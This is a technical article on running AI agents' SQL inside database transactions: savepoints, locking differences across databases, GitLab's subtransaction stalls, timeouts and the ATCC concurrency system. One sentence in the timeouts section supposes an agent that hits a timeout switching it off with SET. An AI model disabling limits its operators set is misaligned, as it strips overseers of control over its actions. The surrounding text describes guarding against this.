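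If a step conflicts with another transaction under repeatable read or serializable isolation, the runtime has to roll back the whole transaction and start again from step 1. Rolling back to a savepoint doesn't help, because the transaction keeps its old snapshot and the retry will hit the same conflict.

If the runtime sends COMMIT after an error has blocked the transaction, PostgreSQL rolls the transaction back and replies with ROLLBACK instead of COMMIT, without raising an error. A runtime that checks only for errors could therefore report 12 refunds to the employee when the database holds none. CYBERTEC, a PostgreSQL consultancy, concludes that an application has to check whether its transaction actually committed. Johnston (2024), in *Document How Commit Handles Aborted Transactions*, proposed adding this behavior to the manual's page on COMMIT, and later noted that it departs from the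 SQL standard. Tom Lane had pointed out the omission in 2006.

MySQL, by contrast, rolls back only the failed statement after an error such as a duplicate key and keeps the transaction active, according to text its documentation team posted in *Bug #100369*. The agent can then correct its statement without a savepoint, but a runtime that doesn't check for errors could also continue past the failed step and commit the rest.

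Savepoints bring some of the same danger to PostgreSQL. Suppose the agent fails at step 3 several times, gives up, and asks to commit. After a ROLLBACK TO, PostgreSQL would accept the commit. The company's books would then show $40 owed to each of 12 customers, but the payout program would never pay them because no payment is marked as refunded. The final check would catch this because it would find 0 marked payments. Atomicity guarantees that all the changes left in the transaction take effect together, even if they don't complete the task.

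### Locks and savepoints in other databases

Rolling back to a savepoint in PostgreSQL releases the locks taken after that savepoint. Undoing step 3 therefore keeps the 12 customers' rows locked from step 2 but lets other programs change all 4,180 payments, including the 12 relevant ones, until the retry. If a customer disputes one of those 12 charges before the retry, and another program sets the payment's status to `disputed`, the second UPDATE will match only 11 payments under read committed. The runtime should then go back to `step_1`, because the list of refunds is out of date.

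By contrast, MySQL's *SAVEPOINT, ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT, and RELEASE SAVEPOINT Statements* explains that when a transaction rolls back to a savepoint, InnoDB undoes the changes but keeps the row locks, except on newly inserted rows. According to the text in the bug report, this is because InnoDB stores row locks in a form that doesn't show which statement took them. Anyone who wanted to change one of the 4,168 unrelated payments on MySQL would therefore have to wait until the refund task ended, even though the database had already undone the mistake. MariaDB, which grew out of MySQL, documents the same behavior in *SAVEPOINT*.

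The manual's rule has an exception when the savepoint is at the very start of a transaction. Lin (2019), in *Bug #95049*, set such a savepoint, updated a row and rolled back to the savepoint. A second transaction could then change the row immediately, although the manual implied that it should wait. Trevor, in *Bug #119490 savepoint*, reported the same behavior in a later version, but found that the lock survived if the first transaction had run a query before setting the savepoint. MySQL probably treats a rollback to a savepoint with nothing before it as a rollback of the whole transaction. In the refund task, it would therefore release the locks after a rollback to `step_1` but keep them after a rollback to `step_3`.

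SQL Server sets a savepoint with SAVE TRANSACTION and rolls back to it with ROLLBACK TRANSACTION, each followed by the savepoint's name. Microsoft's *SAVE TRANSACTION (Transact-SQL)* states that rolling back to a savepoint releases the locks acquired after it, except locks that were converted to a stronger kind or escalated. In escalation, SQL Server replaces many small locks with a single lock on the table. An agent's oversized UPDATE can cause escalation, and the table lock would remain after the rollback. SQL Server also doesn't support savepoints in distributed transactions, which span several databases.

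In SQLite, a small database that runs inside an application, a savepoint can start a transaction without BEGIN. SQLite's *Savepoints* describes SAVEPOINT as a way to create a named transaction, and releasing the outermost savepoint commits the transaction. If a runtime omitted BEGIN, then `SAVEPOINT step_1` followed by `RELEASE step_1` would make the refund rows permanent before the agent reached step 2. PostgreSQL would reject `SAVEPOINT step_1` in this case because it allows savepoints only inside a transaction.

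| | Locks after rollback to a savepoint | Second savepoint with the same name | RELEASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | released | hides the first until released | keeps the changes, no commit |
| MySQL (InnoDB) | row locks mostly kept | deletes the first | keeps the changes, no commit |
| SQL Server | released, except escalated or converted locks | hides the first | no such command |
| SQLite | one writer at a time, no row locks | hides the first until released | commits if outermost |

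Oracle has savepoints too, and like PostgreSQL it accepts ROLLBACK TO without the word SAVEPOINT. Libraries that translate between databases hide some of these differences. For example, jOOQ turns RELEASE into a statement that does nothing on SQL Server (*RELEASE SAVEPOINT statement*). But a library can't hide differences in locking, so a runtime that works well on PostgreSQL may make other users wait on MySQL.

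### The model's context after a partial undo

The model's context still records the undone UPDATE, as it does after a full rollback. But a partial undo is harder to describe to the model because some of the recorded changes remain in place. The refund rows and credits still exist, but the payments are no longer marked. An agent told only that "the transaction was rolled back" might insert the 12 refund rows a second time.

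The runtime's message should therefore cover what it undid, why, and what remains:

> Step 3 changed 4,180 payments but should have changed 12, so it has been undone. Steps 1 and 2 are still in place but not committed. 12 refund rows exist, and 12 balances have gone up by $40. No payment is marked as refunded for task 71. Step 3 needs to be written again.

The figures in this message should come from fresh queries, not from the earlier replies. PostgreSQL has just released the locks on the payments, so another program may have changed them. The agent may also have read data after the faulty UPDATE, and those results are now wrong. If the runtime undoes step 1 and the agent repeats it, the sequence assigns the refunds new numbers, and a later statement that uses the old ones will find no rows.

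Even an accurate message can mislead if it doesn't make clear whether a change has been committed or exists only in the transaction. He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, call the resulting error premature belief activation. In their example, an agent records "order placed" before the database has confirmed the outcome, and an abort or a network timeout then leaves it with a phantom belief. Their remedy is for the database to commit a receipt together with the change, and the agent's new belief takes effect only once the receipt exists. In tests on 28 sequences of events, their prototype prevented every anomaly they deliberately introduced and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each commit. That time includes checking that the evidence, policies and permissions behind a change are still valid.

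The rows that the refund task writes to `refunds` also show whether its transaction committed. If the connection fails after the runtime sends COMMIT but before a reply arrives, the commit may or may not have taken effect, and repeating the task might pay everyone twice. Once the old session has ended, the runtime can open a new connection and count the rows in `refunds` for task 71. Twelve rows mean that the whole transaction committed, and none mean that it didn't. The runtime should report the outcome to the agent only after this check.

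### Transaction commands as tools for the model

So far the runtime has set every savepoint. The alternative is to give the model the transaction commands and let it decide when to use them. Weng, Liu and colleagues built such a toolkit at Alibaba, described in *BridgeScope* (2026). It replaces the usual single tool for running any SQL with a separate tool for each kind of statement, such as `select`, `insert` and `update`, and adds `begin`, `commit` and `rollback`. It has no savepoint tool, so the model can't undo one step without rolling back the whole transaction.

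Weng and colleagues compared BridgeScope with a more typical toolkit that had one tool to read the schema and another to execute SQL. They tested both with GPT-4o and Claude 4 on 150 tasks that only read data and 50 tasks each for inserting, updating and deleting. With BridgeScope's separate tools, the agents opened a transaction whenever they should have, except in a few tasks that they abandoned before running any SQL. With the general SQL tool, they rarely opened one, although they could have sent BEGIN as SQL. Task accuracy was about the same with both toolkits.

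The transaction tools did not visibly increase token use either. (Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes.) On writing tasks that the user was permitted to do, GPT-4o used an average of 6,543 tokens with BridgeScope and 6,746 with the other toolkit, while Claude 4 used 14,652 with BridgeScope and 15,111 with the other. The saving of up to about 80% of tokens that the paper highlights comes from a different feature, which shows the model what the user is allowed to do. When a user with read-only access asked for a change, Claude 4 abandoned the task after 2,194 tokens instead of 12,109.

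The result suggests that models are much more likely to use transactions when a tool's name reminds them to, though part of the effect may come from BridgeScope's prompt, which is also designed to encourage proper use of transactions. Weng and colleagues did not report how often the agents noticed a wrong write and rolled it back, which is harder than opening a transaction and is what would have mattered in the refund task. An agent that thinks its UPDATE was correct will call `commit`, and BridgeScope's permission checks would not stop it, because the agent is allowed to update `payments`.

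Savepoints set by the runtime don't depend on the model's judgement. Peewee, the Python library from the first refund example, already sets them for nested blocks, so the loop is short:

```python
with db.atomic():                            # BEGIN
    for step in steps:
        report = None
        for attempt in range(3):
            sql = ask_model(step, report)
            try:
                with db.atomic():            # SAVEPOINT
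                    result = db.execute_sql(sql)
                    if result.rowcount != step.expected_rows:
                        raise WrongRowCount(result.rowcount)
                break                        # the step stands
            except (DatabaseError, WrongRowCount) as error:
                report = describe(error, db) # after ROLLBACK TO
        else:
            raise StepFailed(step)           # undoes every step
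    final_check(db)                          # raises an error on failure
```

If a step fails three times, the error leaves the outer block and Peewee rolls back the whole task. This avoids a half-finished refund, in which the agent gives up on step 3 and commits the rest. The loop releases each savepoint once its step has passed, so it can't return to step 2 without restarting the task. It also keeps the transaction open while the model writes each statement, and using many savepoints slows down a busy database.

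The runtime can put a savepoint before every statement, but it can't identify where a step should begin, and the model may issue three statements that make sense only together. A sensible compromise is to let the model mark where a step starts and name the step it wants undone, while the runtime still sends the commands.

This works only if the runtime has information about how the database tool behaves. For example, a BEGIN sent over one connection has no effect on an UPDATE sent over another, so a tool that uses a new connection for each call can't hold a transaction open. Many database tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. MCP lets a tool carry short labels about its behavior, such as whether it only reads data. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) found that these standard labels can't fully express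 any of the transactional capabilities it examined, and proposes reusable contracts that would. Until tools come with something like that, developers have to find out for themselves whether a tool's `rollback` covers earlier calls.

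## GitLab's removal of savepoints and what it shows about their cost

Setting a savepoint takes almost no work, so a runtime can usually set one before every step of an agent's task. On a busy PostgreSQL system, however, savepoints can slow down unrelated queries. In 2021, GitLab, whose website stores and tests software for other companies, traced a summer of intermittent stalls to this effect and removed every savepoint from its application. Those savepoints came from ordinary web code, but an agent's task can produce the same conditions.

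### Stalls on the replicas

GitLab.com has a primary database server that handles all writes, and replicas that copy the primary's changes and answer read-only queries. On 24 June 2021, queries from the service that hands out automated test jobs began to time out, and a backlog of jobs built up (GitLab, 2021). Over the following weeks, the database repeatedly stalled for minutes, giving users error pages, and then recovered just as suddenly. The problem could last 15 minutes and then not recur for days. The engineers named it Nessie, after the Loch Ness Monster.

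GitLab began to sample what each database connection was waiting for. The stalled queries were all waiting for an internal lock that PostgreSQL uses when it looks up subtransactions, the smaller transactions that savepoints start. *Subtransactions in PL/pgSQL* (Albe, 2020) had shown that PostgreSQL slows down when one transaction has more than 64 of them. GitLab therefore made its application log every transaction with more than 32 savepoints, but none nested more than 10.

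The stalls affected only the replicas, and each coincided with a long transaction on the primary, usually one run by the process that cleans up dead row versions. Catalin Irimie, a support engineer at GitLab, read PostgreSQL's source code and asked whether savepoints spread over many transactions could overflow a shared buffer. Nikolay Samokhvalov, a database consultant, added a replica and a long transaction to the tests and reproduced the stall within a day. The replicas' throughput fell from about 360,000 transactions per second to 50,000 when the long transaction began, and recovered as soon as it ended.

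### Why readers have to look up subtransactions

PostgreSQL labels row versions written after a savepoint with the subtransaction's number instead of the main transaction's. Suppose the refund task's main transaction has number 5000. The refund rows from step 1 might have 5001 and the new balances 5002. The marked payments would then have 5004, because the failed attempt at step 3 used 5003.

When another user's query finds a payment labelled 5004, it has to check whether that change has committed. The answer depends on transaction 5000, since a subtransaction can't commit on its own. The query can usually tell from its snapshot, which lists the transactions and subtransactions that were running when PostgreSQL took it. If 5004 is on the list, the query ignores the new version. But the list can be incomplete, and PostgreSQL then has to look up the parent of 5004 in a set of files called `pg_subtrans`,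 which it reads through a small buffer in memory.

On the primary, the list becomes incomplete when one session has too many subtransactions, because each session can publish at most 64 of their numbers. This limit is set in PostgreSQL's source file *proc.h*, where it is described as a "guessed-at value". Once a session exceeds it, PostgreSQL marks every new snapshot as overflowed, including those of users working on other tables.

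A replica has no access to the primary's sessions, so it uses the primary's log to track which transactions are running. To save space, PostgreSQL can drop subtransaction numbers from the replica's list and record only the highest number it dropped. It then treats the replica's snapshots as incomplete until every transaction up to that number has finished. This takes moments if all transactions are short, but a long transaction prolongs it. Meanwhile, readers have to look up every number issued since the long transaction began, even those of transactions that never used a savepoint.

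In 2021 the buffer had 32 pages with 2,048 numbers each, or 65,536 in total. In Samokhvalov's test, the writers used that many in about 18 seconds. After that, PostgreSQL kept replacing pages in the buffer, and readers queued for the lock. GitLab's experiments showed that a single savepoint during a long transaction could cause the problem if there were enough other writes, so using fewer savepoints would not have been a reliable fix.

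### Three benchmarks

Samokhvalov (2021) published the scripts for a similar test in *PostgreSQL subtransactions considered harmful*. On the primary, 15 connections each repeatedly set three savepoints and updated one of 10,000 rows, while a separate session opened a transaction, obtained a transaction number and slept for five minutes. On the replica, other connections read the same 10,000 rows. The replica's throughput fell by a factor of about ten, although neither its processors nor its disks were saturated, so an administrator who monitored only those would miss the cause.

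More recently, Nidzwetzki and Berube tested the 64-number limit on PostgreSQL 18.4 in *The dangers of Postgres subtransactions*. While 16 connections inserted, counted and deleted rows, another connection opened a transaction that exceeded the limit and left it open for over a minute. The primary lost almost all of its throughput, then recovered within about ten seconds after that transaction ended.

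| Test | Server measured | Change | Transactions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albe, version 12 | primary | 90 savepoints per transaction instead of 60 | 167 → 69 |
| Samokhvalov, version 14 beta | replica | a long transaction starts on the primary | 210,000 → 20,000 |
| Nidzwetzki and Berube, version 18.4 | primary | one other transaction passes the limit | 7,200 → 160 |

The drop in Albe's test is partly due to its longer transactions. With 50% more steps per transaction, 167 would fall to about 111 even without any overflow. The other two tests avoid this problem because the transactions they measured stayed the same throughout. All three tests used artificial workloads designed to show the effect, so the drop on a real system could be quite different.

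Nidzwetzki and Berube also found that a new replica may reject all queries if it starts while a transaction on the primary is over the limit. The replica can't determine which transactions were running, so it has to wait until they end. A company that adds replicas to handle a surge in traffic couldn't use them until then.

### What GitLab removed

Many of GitLab's savepoints protected a "find or create" operation. In the post's example, an online shop needs a credit account for a customer who places an order. If two orders arrive at once, both transactions may try to create the account, and the second gets a duplicate error. With a savepoint before the INSERT, the second transaction can undo the failed INSERT, read the account the first one created, and continue with the order.

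GitLab rewrote some of these operations with PostgreSQL's ON CONFLICT clause, which states in advance what to do about a duplicate:

```sql
INSERT INTO credit_accounts (customer_id)
VALUES (1)
ON CONFLICT (customer_id) DO NOTHING;
```

No error occurs, so there is nothing to undo. GitLab moved other updates out of subtransactions, and in a few places accepted that finding and creating a record would no longer be atomic. It focused on subtransactions rather than long transactions because it believed that many long transactions came from PostgreSQL's own cleaning process. The stalls had not returned when GitLab published its post. According to GitLab's *PostgreSQL subtransactions*, a guide for its operations staff, the company now checks every transaction from its main application and logs any savepoint it finds.

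An agent's runtime can copy only part of GitLab's approach. GitLab's programmers knew which error each savepoint was there to catch, so they could write a statement that avoided it. A runtime sets savepoints because no one knows in advance what the model will get wrong.

### When an agent's task reaches the limit

If every step of a task writes under its own savepoint, the 64th step fills the session's list and the 65th overflows it. The refund task has only three steps, but if the runtime repeated them for each customer within one transaction, it would overflow the list at the second step for the 22nd customer.

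Steps that only read can count toward the limit too. A read alone doesn't give a subtransaction a number, but according to PostgreSQL's documentation, a write gives one to its own subtransaction and to all those that enclose it. If the runtime leaves every savepoint open, each new one is nested inside the earlier ones, so a single write gives them all numbers. An agent that makes four queries before each write, with a savepoint before each statement, would then pass the limit at its 13th write.

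It is less clear whether releasing a savepoint helps. According to the documentation, only open subtransactions count toward the limit, meaning those neither rolled back nor released. According to the comment in the source code, all subtransactions that haven't aborted count, which would include released ones. Samokhvalov set and released 100 savepoints per transaction and saw no slowdown, but Nidzwetzki and Berube's example of an overflow includes a loop of 70 subtransactions, each of which ends before the next begins. A runtime should assume the stricter count, under which only a rollback frees a place. The Peewee loop for the refund task releases its savepoints, so on that count it would still overflow at the 65th successful step.

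Some savepoints don't appear in the runtime's code. PostgreSQL's Java driver has an `autosave` option that sets one before every statement. Functions written in PL/pgSQL, the database's own language, start a subtransaction for each block that handles errors, and Albe warns that a trigger, a function that runs automatically when rows change, may do this for every row. Suppose the `payments` table has a trigger that writes an audit record inside such a block. The agent's faulty UPDATE would then start 4,180 subtransactions before the runtime received a row count. Rolling back to `step_3` would undo the changes, but the session would remain marked as overflowed until the whole transaction ended.

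A much shorter task can cause a stall when replicas answer queries. The long transaction in Samokhvalov's test did nothing except obtain a transaction ID, which an agent's transaction gets at its first write. If the runtime then keeps the transaction open while the model writes the next statement, or while a person reviews the result as in GoEx's versioning mode, it becomes the long transaction. The savepoints can come from the same task or from any other program that writes to the database. A small company with one server and moderate traffic would probably never notice, because the stall also requires a high rate of writes and many reads of recently changed rows.

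### Changes in PostgreSQL since 2021

Before version 17, PostgreSQL's source code fixed the size of the lookup buffer. GitLab tested patches by Andrey Borodin, a PostgreSQL developer, that made the size adjustable, and the stalls disappeared with a buffer of 100 MB. But GitLab didn't want to maintain its own modified PostgreSQL, and doing so would not have helped customers who run GitLab on their own servers.

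Version 17, released in 2024, added a setting for the buffer's size, `subtransaction_buffers`, and Luzanov notes that it also made lookups in such buffers much faster. According to PostgreSQL's *Resource Consumption*, the default size is 1/512 of the server's main memory buffer, with a minimum of 16 pages and a maximum of 1,024. The main buffer is typically 128 MB by default, which gives 32 pages, as in earlier versions. A main buffer of 4 GB or more gives 1,024 pages. An administrator can increase `subtransaction_buffers`, but has to restart the server to apply the change.

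Dividing the buffer's capacity by the rate at which the system uses transaction numbers gives a rough idea of how long a transaction can stay open before the numbers no longer fit:

| Numbers used per second | 32 pages | 1,024 pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66 seconds | 35 minutes |
| 3,600 (about the rate in the 18-second test) | 18 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 10,000 | 7 seconds | 3.5 minutes |

Savepoints shorten these times because each subtransaction that writes also uses a transaction number. Samokhvalov points out that 1,000 transactions per second, with ten writing subtransactions each, use 11,000 numbers per second. The larger buffer gives an agent enough time for several model calls, but not necessarily enough to wait for a person who is at lunch.

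A larger buffer probably helps less with the 64-number limit on the primary. In Nidzwetzki and Berube's test, queries spent much of their time acquiring the buffer's lock, which they would need even if every page were already in memory. The release notes for version 19 (PostgreSQL, 2026), published on 19 November, list no change to subtransactions, and the limit is still 64. Raising it means recompiling PostgreSQL. For more than a decade, the developers have discussed basing snapshots on the order of commits instead of a list of running transactions, but they haven't adopted the idea.

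PostgreSQL 19 makes one use of savepoints unnecessary. Its new ON CONFLICT DO SELECT clause returns the existing row when an INSERT would duplicate it, so a program can find or create a record in a single statement.

### Using fewer savepoints and shorter transactions

GitLab advised everyone who runs PostgreSQL with read replicas to remove all subtransactions "until further notice". That was sensible for a very busy site in 2021, but it is too strict for most agents today. A three-step refund uses far fewer subtransaction numbers than the limit of 64, and its savepoints keep the agent from having to repeat correct work. The runtime can count the savepoints it sets and stop well before 64.

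The runtime can often divide a longer task into several transactions. If the agent refunds each customer in a separate transaction, no transaction needs more than three savepoints or lasts longer than three steps. A failure at the eighth customer then leaves seven refunds in place, which is acceptable here because each refund is complete on its own. But the runtime has to check the list of 12 payments and the $480 total before the first commit, because it can't roll back the whole task after that.

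The runtime can catch some errors, such as a misspelled column name, without a savepoint. It can send the statement over a second connection with EXPLAIN in front, which makes PostgreSQL parse and plan the statement without running it. This doesn't work if the statement uses a table that the agent created in the open transaction, because that table isn't visible to the second connection.

Locking rows before a savepoint causes a separate problem. As a precaution, a runtime might lock the 12 payments with SELECT FOR UPDATE, set a savepoint and then let the agent update them. Samokhvalov cites Nelson Elhage, an engineer whose database almost stopped under load because of this sequence of steps. PostgreSQL records the transaction and its subtransaction as separate holders of the same row lock, and the structure it uses for this performs poorly under heavy traffic. Elhage's team solved the problem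 by turning off the savepoints that Django, a web framework, sets by default.

PostgreSQL can also enforce short transactions. The setting `transaction_timeout` limits a transaction's total length, and `idle_in_transaction_session_timeout` ends a session that has sent nothing for too long while a transaction is open. The second suits agents because the session sits idle while the model generates its next step. Either timeout rolls back the whole task, not only the current step.

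To find the cause of a slowdown, administrators can check the age of the oldest open transaction and how many queries are waiting for `SubtransSLRU`, the current name of the lock in GitLab's investigation. PostgreSQL 16 added the function `pg_stat_get_backend_subxact`, which shows how many subtransactions a session has and whether its subtransaction cache has overflowed. If the session belongs to an agent, ending its transaction should restore normal speed within seconds, but the agent will lose its uncommitted work.

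## ATCC: database locks held while a model thinks

GitLab's stalls happened when a transaction stayed open too long. An agent's transaction usually stays open because it is waiting for a model call, which takes seconds or sometimes minutes, and the database holds the transaction's locks throughout. ATCC, a research system from March 2026, tries to limit the harm by choosing when an agent should lock rows and which ones.

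### One locked row and a full connection pool

Suppose the company keeps a running total of each day's takings in a single row, which every payment and refund updates. These updates have to happen one after another, so if each transaction locks the row for *h* seconds, the row can take at most 1/*h* updates per second. The billing program holds the lock for 3 ms, which allows about 333 updates per second. If every transaction instead held the lock while an agent thought for 45 seconds between updating the total and the runtime's commit, the row could take only one update every 45 seconds.

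A single agent holding a lock on one row can block the whole billing program. Say that 20 requests per second need the row, and the program has a pool of 100 database connections. Each waiting request occupies a connection, so all 100 are in use after 5 seconds. The program then can't serve anyone, including customers who only want to read an old invoice, because their requests need a connection too.

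By the time the agent commits, 900 requests have arrived. The database can then process 333 requests per second on that row while 20 new ones arrive each second, so the backlog takes about 3 seconds to clear. To the staff this looks like a 40-second outage that ended by itself, and the agent's log records a successful task.

A transaction locks a row when it writes to it, not at BEGIN. If the agent updates the running total immediately before the commit, that row is again locked for only a few milliseconds, even though the transaction still takes 45 seconds. The runtime could also update the total itself instead of leaving it to the agent. But someone has to know which rows are busy, and any final review by a person would have to come before the update.

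### Deadlocks, dead rows and idle connections

Long transactions also make deadlocks more likely. For example, the refund agent might credit a customer's balance in step 2 and then think about step 3. Meanwhile, a support program marks the same customer's payment as disputed, which locks the payment's row, and then tries to update the customer's row, which the agent has locked. When the agent tries to mark the payment as refunded, each transaction is waiting for the other. Two 3 ms transactions would have to run at almost exactly the same time to deadlock like this, but an agent that thinks for 20 seconds between the steps gives the other program 20 seconds to lock the payment.

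PostgreSQL's documentation recommends that all programs lock rows in the same order. Programmers can follow this advice, but a model that writes its SQL as it goes may choose a different order each time. The documentation also warns against relying on which transaction the database will abort to end a deadlock. If it aborts the agent's, rolling back to `step_3` doesn't help, because the agent would still hold its lock on the customer's row from step 2, the support program would still be waiting for that row, and the retry would deadlock again. The runtime has to roll back to `step_2` so that the support program can finish. In tests where several agents locked shared data before using it, *CoAgent* (2026) recorded 0.81 deadlocks per trial.

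An open transaction also delays the removal of old row versions, because PostgreSQL must keep any version that a transaction might still need to read. In a demonstration by CYBERTEC, the cleanup command VACUUM found 50,000 dead row versions in a test table and removed none. VACUUM removes a version only if the transaction that deleted it is older than the oldest one still active. This rule applies regardless of which tables the old transaction has used, so an agent that has touched only `payments` can delay cleanup throughout the database.

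At 1,000 updates per second, a half-hour review leaves 1.8 million dead versions. According to PostgreSQL's *Routine Vacuuming*, an ordinary VACUUM then makes their space available for new rows but mostly doesn't return it to the operating system. One forgotten review can therefore leave the table larger until an administrator runs VACUUM FULL, which blocks all other use of the table while it runs.

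Finally, every open transaction needs its own connection, even while idle. In theory, 100 connections can complete about 33,000 transactions per second if each takes 3 ms, but only 2.2 per second if each takes 45 seconds. A company that runs hundreds of agents at once would run out of connections even if no two agents ever touched the same row.

### Timeouts and what the agent loses

PostgreSQL has three settings that limit these costs, described in PostgreSQL's *Client Connection Defaults*. All three are off by default.

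| Setting | What it limits | What happens at the limit | Uncommitted work that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lock_timeout` | the wait for one lock | PostgreSQL cancels the statement | earlier steps, if there is a savepoint |
| `idle_in_transaction_session_timeout` | one pause between statements | PostgreSQL ends the session | none |
| `transaction_timeout` | the whole transaction | PostgreSQL ends the session | none |

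The lock timeout is most useful on the other programs. If the billing program stops waiting for a lock after one second, at most about 20 of its connections are waiting at any time, and the pool never fills. The updates still fail and the program has to retry them, but customers can read their invoices. On the agent's own connection, the limit applies to each lock separately, so an UPDATE of 12 rows with a one-second limit could wait almost 12 seconds without an error.

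The idle timeout has a similar gap. As *all your gucs in a row idle in transaction session timeout* explains, PostgreSQL restarts the timer whenever it finishes a command and waits for the next one. With a limit of 30 seconds, an agent that thinks for 25 seconds before each of ten statements can hold its first lock for about four minutes. A shorter limit would end healthy tasks during a slow model call. It is therefore better to cap the transaction's total duration with `transaction_timeout`, available since PostgreSQL 17, and to use the idle timeout to catch a runtime that has crashed or hung.

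PostgreSQL advises against setting the lock and transaction limits in the server's configuration file, because they would then apply to every session. The runtime can set them for its own session instead:

```sql
SET lock_timeout = '2s';
SET idle_in_transaction_session_timeout = '60s';
SET transaction_timeout = '3min';
```

Any user can change these values, so the runtime has to refuse SET from the model. Otherwise, an agent that hits a limit may switch it off. The runtime should also refuse PREPARE TRANSACTION, which detaches a transaction from its session so that a program can commit it later. The transaction timeout doesn't apply to prepared transactions.

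PostgreSQL sends the message "terminating connection due to idle-in-transaction timeout" when it ends a session that has sat idle in a transaction, according to Bytebase's *Postgres Timeout Explained*. The agent loses its uncommitted steps, its savepoints and any temporary tables. The outcome can be worse if the database library reconnects automatically, because the agent's next UPDATE would arrive on a new connection with no transaction open and take effect at once under autocommit. After a lost connection, the runtime should pause the task until it has sent a new BEGIN.

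If the runtime has saved the SQL of each step that passed its check, it can rerun those statements in a few milliseconds after a rollback. It must also repeat the checks, because the data may have changed. If it hasn't saved the SQL, the model has to work everything out again.

### Locking early or checking late

*ATCC*, by Zhou, Wang and colleagues at Northeastern University in China (2026), mainly addresses the overhead of repeated thinking. It defines an agentic transaction as the SQL statements that an agent issues to complete a task, wrapped in a single transaction. This is narrower than the definition by Sun and colleagues, which covers every tool call in the task and allows a commit only if the result meets the task's conditions. ATCC deals only with conflicts between transactions, so it would commit the 4,180 wrong refunds if nobody else had touched those rows.

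To study such transactions, Zhou and colleagues built a flight-booking agent that searches for routes, narrows them down by price and preference, and reserves a seat. Its transactions took about 20 seconds on average and contained between 4 and 20 statements, compared with 0.3 ms and 3 statements for an ordinary program. Two runs of the same request shared less than half of their plan.

The runs did follow a common pattern of three phases. In the explore phase, the agent used about half of its statements to read widely. In the refine phase, it looked more closely at a few candidates. Over 90% of the writes came in the final commit phase, which touched only 3% of the rows. If the transaction then failed, the agent often had to repeat 8 to 15 statements, and the worst failures wasted about 100,000 tokens.

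Databases have two classic ways to handle conflicts, and neither suits agents. Pessimistic control locks rows as the transaction uses them, so other transactions wait while the model thinks. Optimistic control takes no locks at first. It records the version of each row the transaction reads, buffers the writes, and checks at commit whether any row it read has changed. If one has, the transaction starts again.

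Late checks often fail for agents because their transactions last so long. If other programs change each row at random, *u* times per second on average, then a transaction that reads *n* rows and lasts *T* seconds passes the check with probability e^(−*nuT*). Suppose a transaction reads 12 rows that each change once every ten minutes on average. It passes 99.99% of the time if it lasts 3 ms, but only 41% of the time if it lasts 45 seconds. If the agent reads 100 such rows while exploring, instead of 12, the chance for a 45-second transaction falls to about 1 in 1,800, and the agent will retry almost indefinitely.

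*Position* (2026) concludes that databases need new methods for agents, such as schedulers that account for contention. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) favors locking early wherever a wasted model call is a greater loss than the work the lock prevents.

### How ATCC switches

ATCC starts every transaction optimistically, on the grounds that an agent mostly reads at first and has little to lose. It then watches the transaction for signs of its phase and of trouble:

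| What ATCC observes | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| long pauses between statements | much thinking, which would be expensive to repeat |
| many new rows in each statement | the agent is exploring |
| the same rows in consecutive statements | the agent is refining or committing |
| several writes in a row | the agent is committing |
| busy rows, long waits, earlier restarts | a conflict is likely |

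It also looks at the whole database, for example at how many transactions are failing and how long the lock queues are.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) uses these observations to choose an action. ATCC can continue without locks, lock the busy rows, lock the quiet ones as well, or raise the transaction's priority. It chooses separately for rows read and rows written. The reward goes up with commits and throughput and down with aborts and delays, and it also counts the statements and thinking time already used. Calling the trained model takes several milliseconds, which is too long for a database that completes transactions in under a millisecond, so ATCC turns the policy into a lookup table and updates its decisions in the background.

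When a transaction switches to locking, ATCC first compares each row it is about to lock with the version the agent read. If another transaction has changed the row since, ATCC aborts the agent's transaction immediately, so the agent doesn't spend another minute thinking only for the transaction to fail at commit. Otherwise ATCC takes the lock and holds it until the transaction ends. It never switches the transaction back to working without locks, because other transactions could then change rows the agent has already relied on. At commit, ATCC checks the versions of any rows it left unlocked.

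Even while the agent holds a write lock, ATCC keeps the new value in the transaction's private memory until the commit, so other programs can still read the old value. This matters in the engine ATCC uses, but PostgreSQL already lets readers see the old row version, so its users would gain only from the other parts of the design.

If two transactions want the same lock, the one with the higher priority wins. A transaction with lower priority waits for the lock. One with higher priority takes it and aborts the holder, in a variant of an older scheme called Wound-Wait. In the older scheme priority depends only on age, but ATCC calculates it from four quantities:

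Priority = ⌊α · statements / Δs⌋ + ⌊β · time blocked / Δb⌋ + ⌊λ · retries⌋ + ⌊ρ · thinking time / Δi⌋

The letters α, β, λ and ρ are weights, the Δs are units, and the brackets round down. Suppose a transaction earns one point for every four statements, every ten seconds of waiting, every retry and every ten seconds of thinking. An agent that has sent 8 statements, thought for 45 seconds and restarted once has 2 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 7 points. A billing transaction with three statements has none. If the two conflict, the billing transaction aborts and runs again, which delays it by a few milliseconds, and the agent keeps its work.

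Priorities that change during a transaction can bring deadlocks back. An agent might be waiting for a row held by a higher-priority transaction when its own priority rises above the holder's. If the holder then needs one of the agent's rows, it has to wait too, and neither can continue. ATCC prevents this by rechecking a transaction's pending lock requests whenever its priority rises, so the agent can take the row it was waiting for. Once a transaction starts to commit, no other transaction can take its locks.

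The formula can overestimate thinking when writes are checked. ATCC has no access to the model, so it estimates thinking from the time between two statements. If a person reviews the result in between, as in GoEx's versioning mode, that time also counts as thinking. A long delay in the review would give the transaction a very high priority even though the model used no tokens during it.

### What the tests measured

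Zhou and colleagues built ATCC into the in-memory engine of openGauss, an open-source database. The code, published as iDC-NEU's *ATCC*, is based on openGauss 2.0.0. They compared ATCC with six other methods. Wound-Wait, which uses locks, and Silo, which uses late checks, are the classic extremes. MOCC and Plor combine locks with late checks, Polaris adds priorities to late checks, and Polyjuice learns a policy in advance for a fixed set of transactions.

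Most of the tests used two standard database benchmarks. YCSB reads and writes single rows in a large table, with ten operations per transaction in these tests, and TPC-C simulates a wholesaler's orders and payments. Except in one test that varied the mix, 80% of the clients imitated agents by pausing at random between operations, and the rest were ordinary programs. The flight-booking test used a real model, ChatGPT-4.0.

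| Workload | Agent transactions completed per second with ATCC |
|---|---|
| YCSB, few conflicts | similar to Silo |
| YCSB, moderate conflicts | 18.1 times Polaris, 76.9 times Polyjuice |
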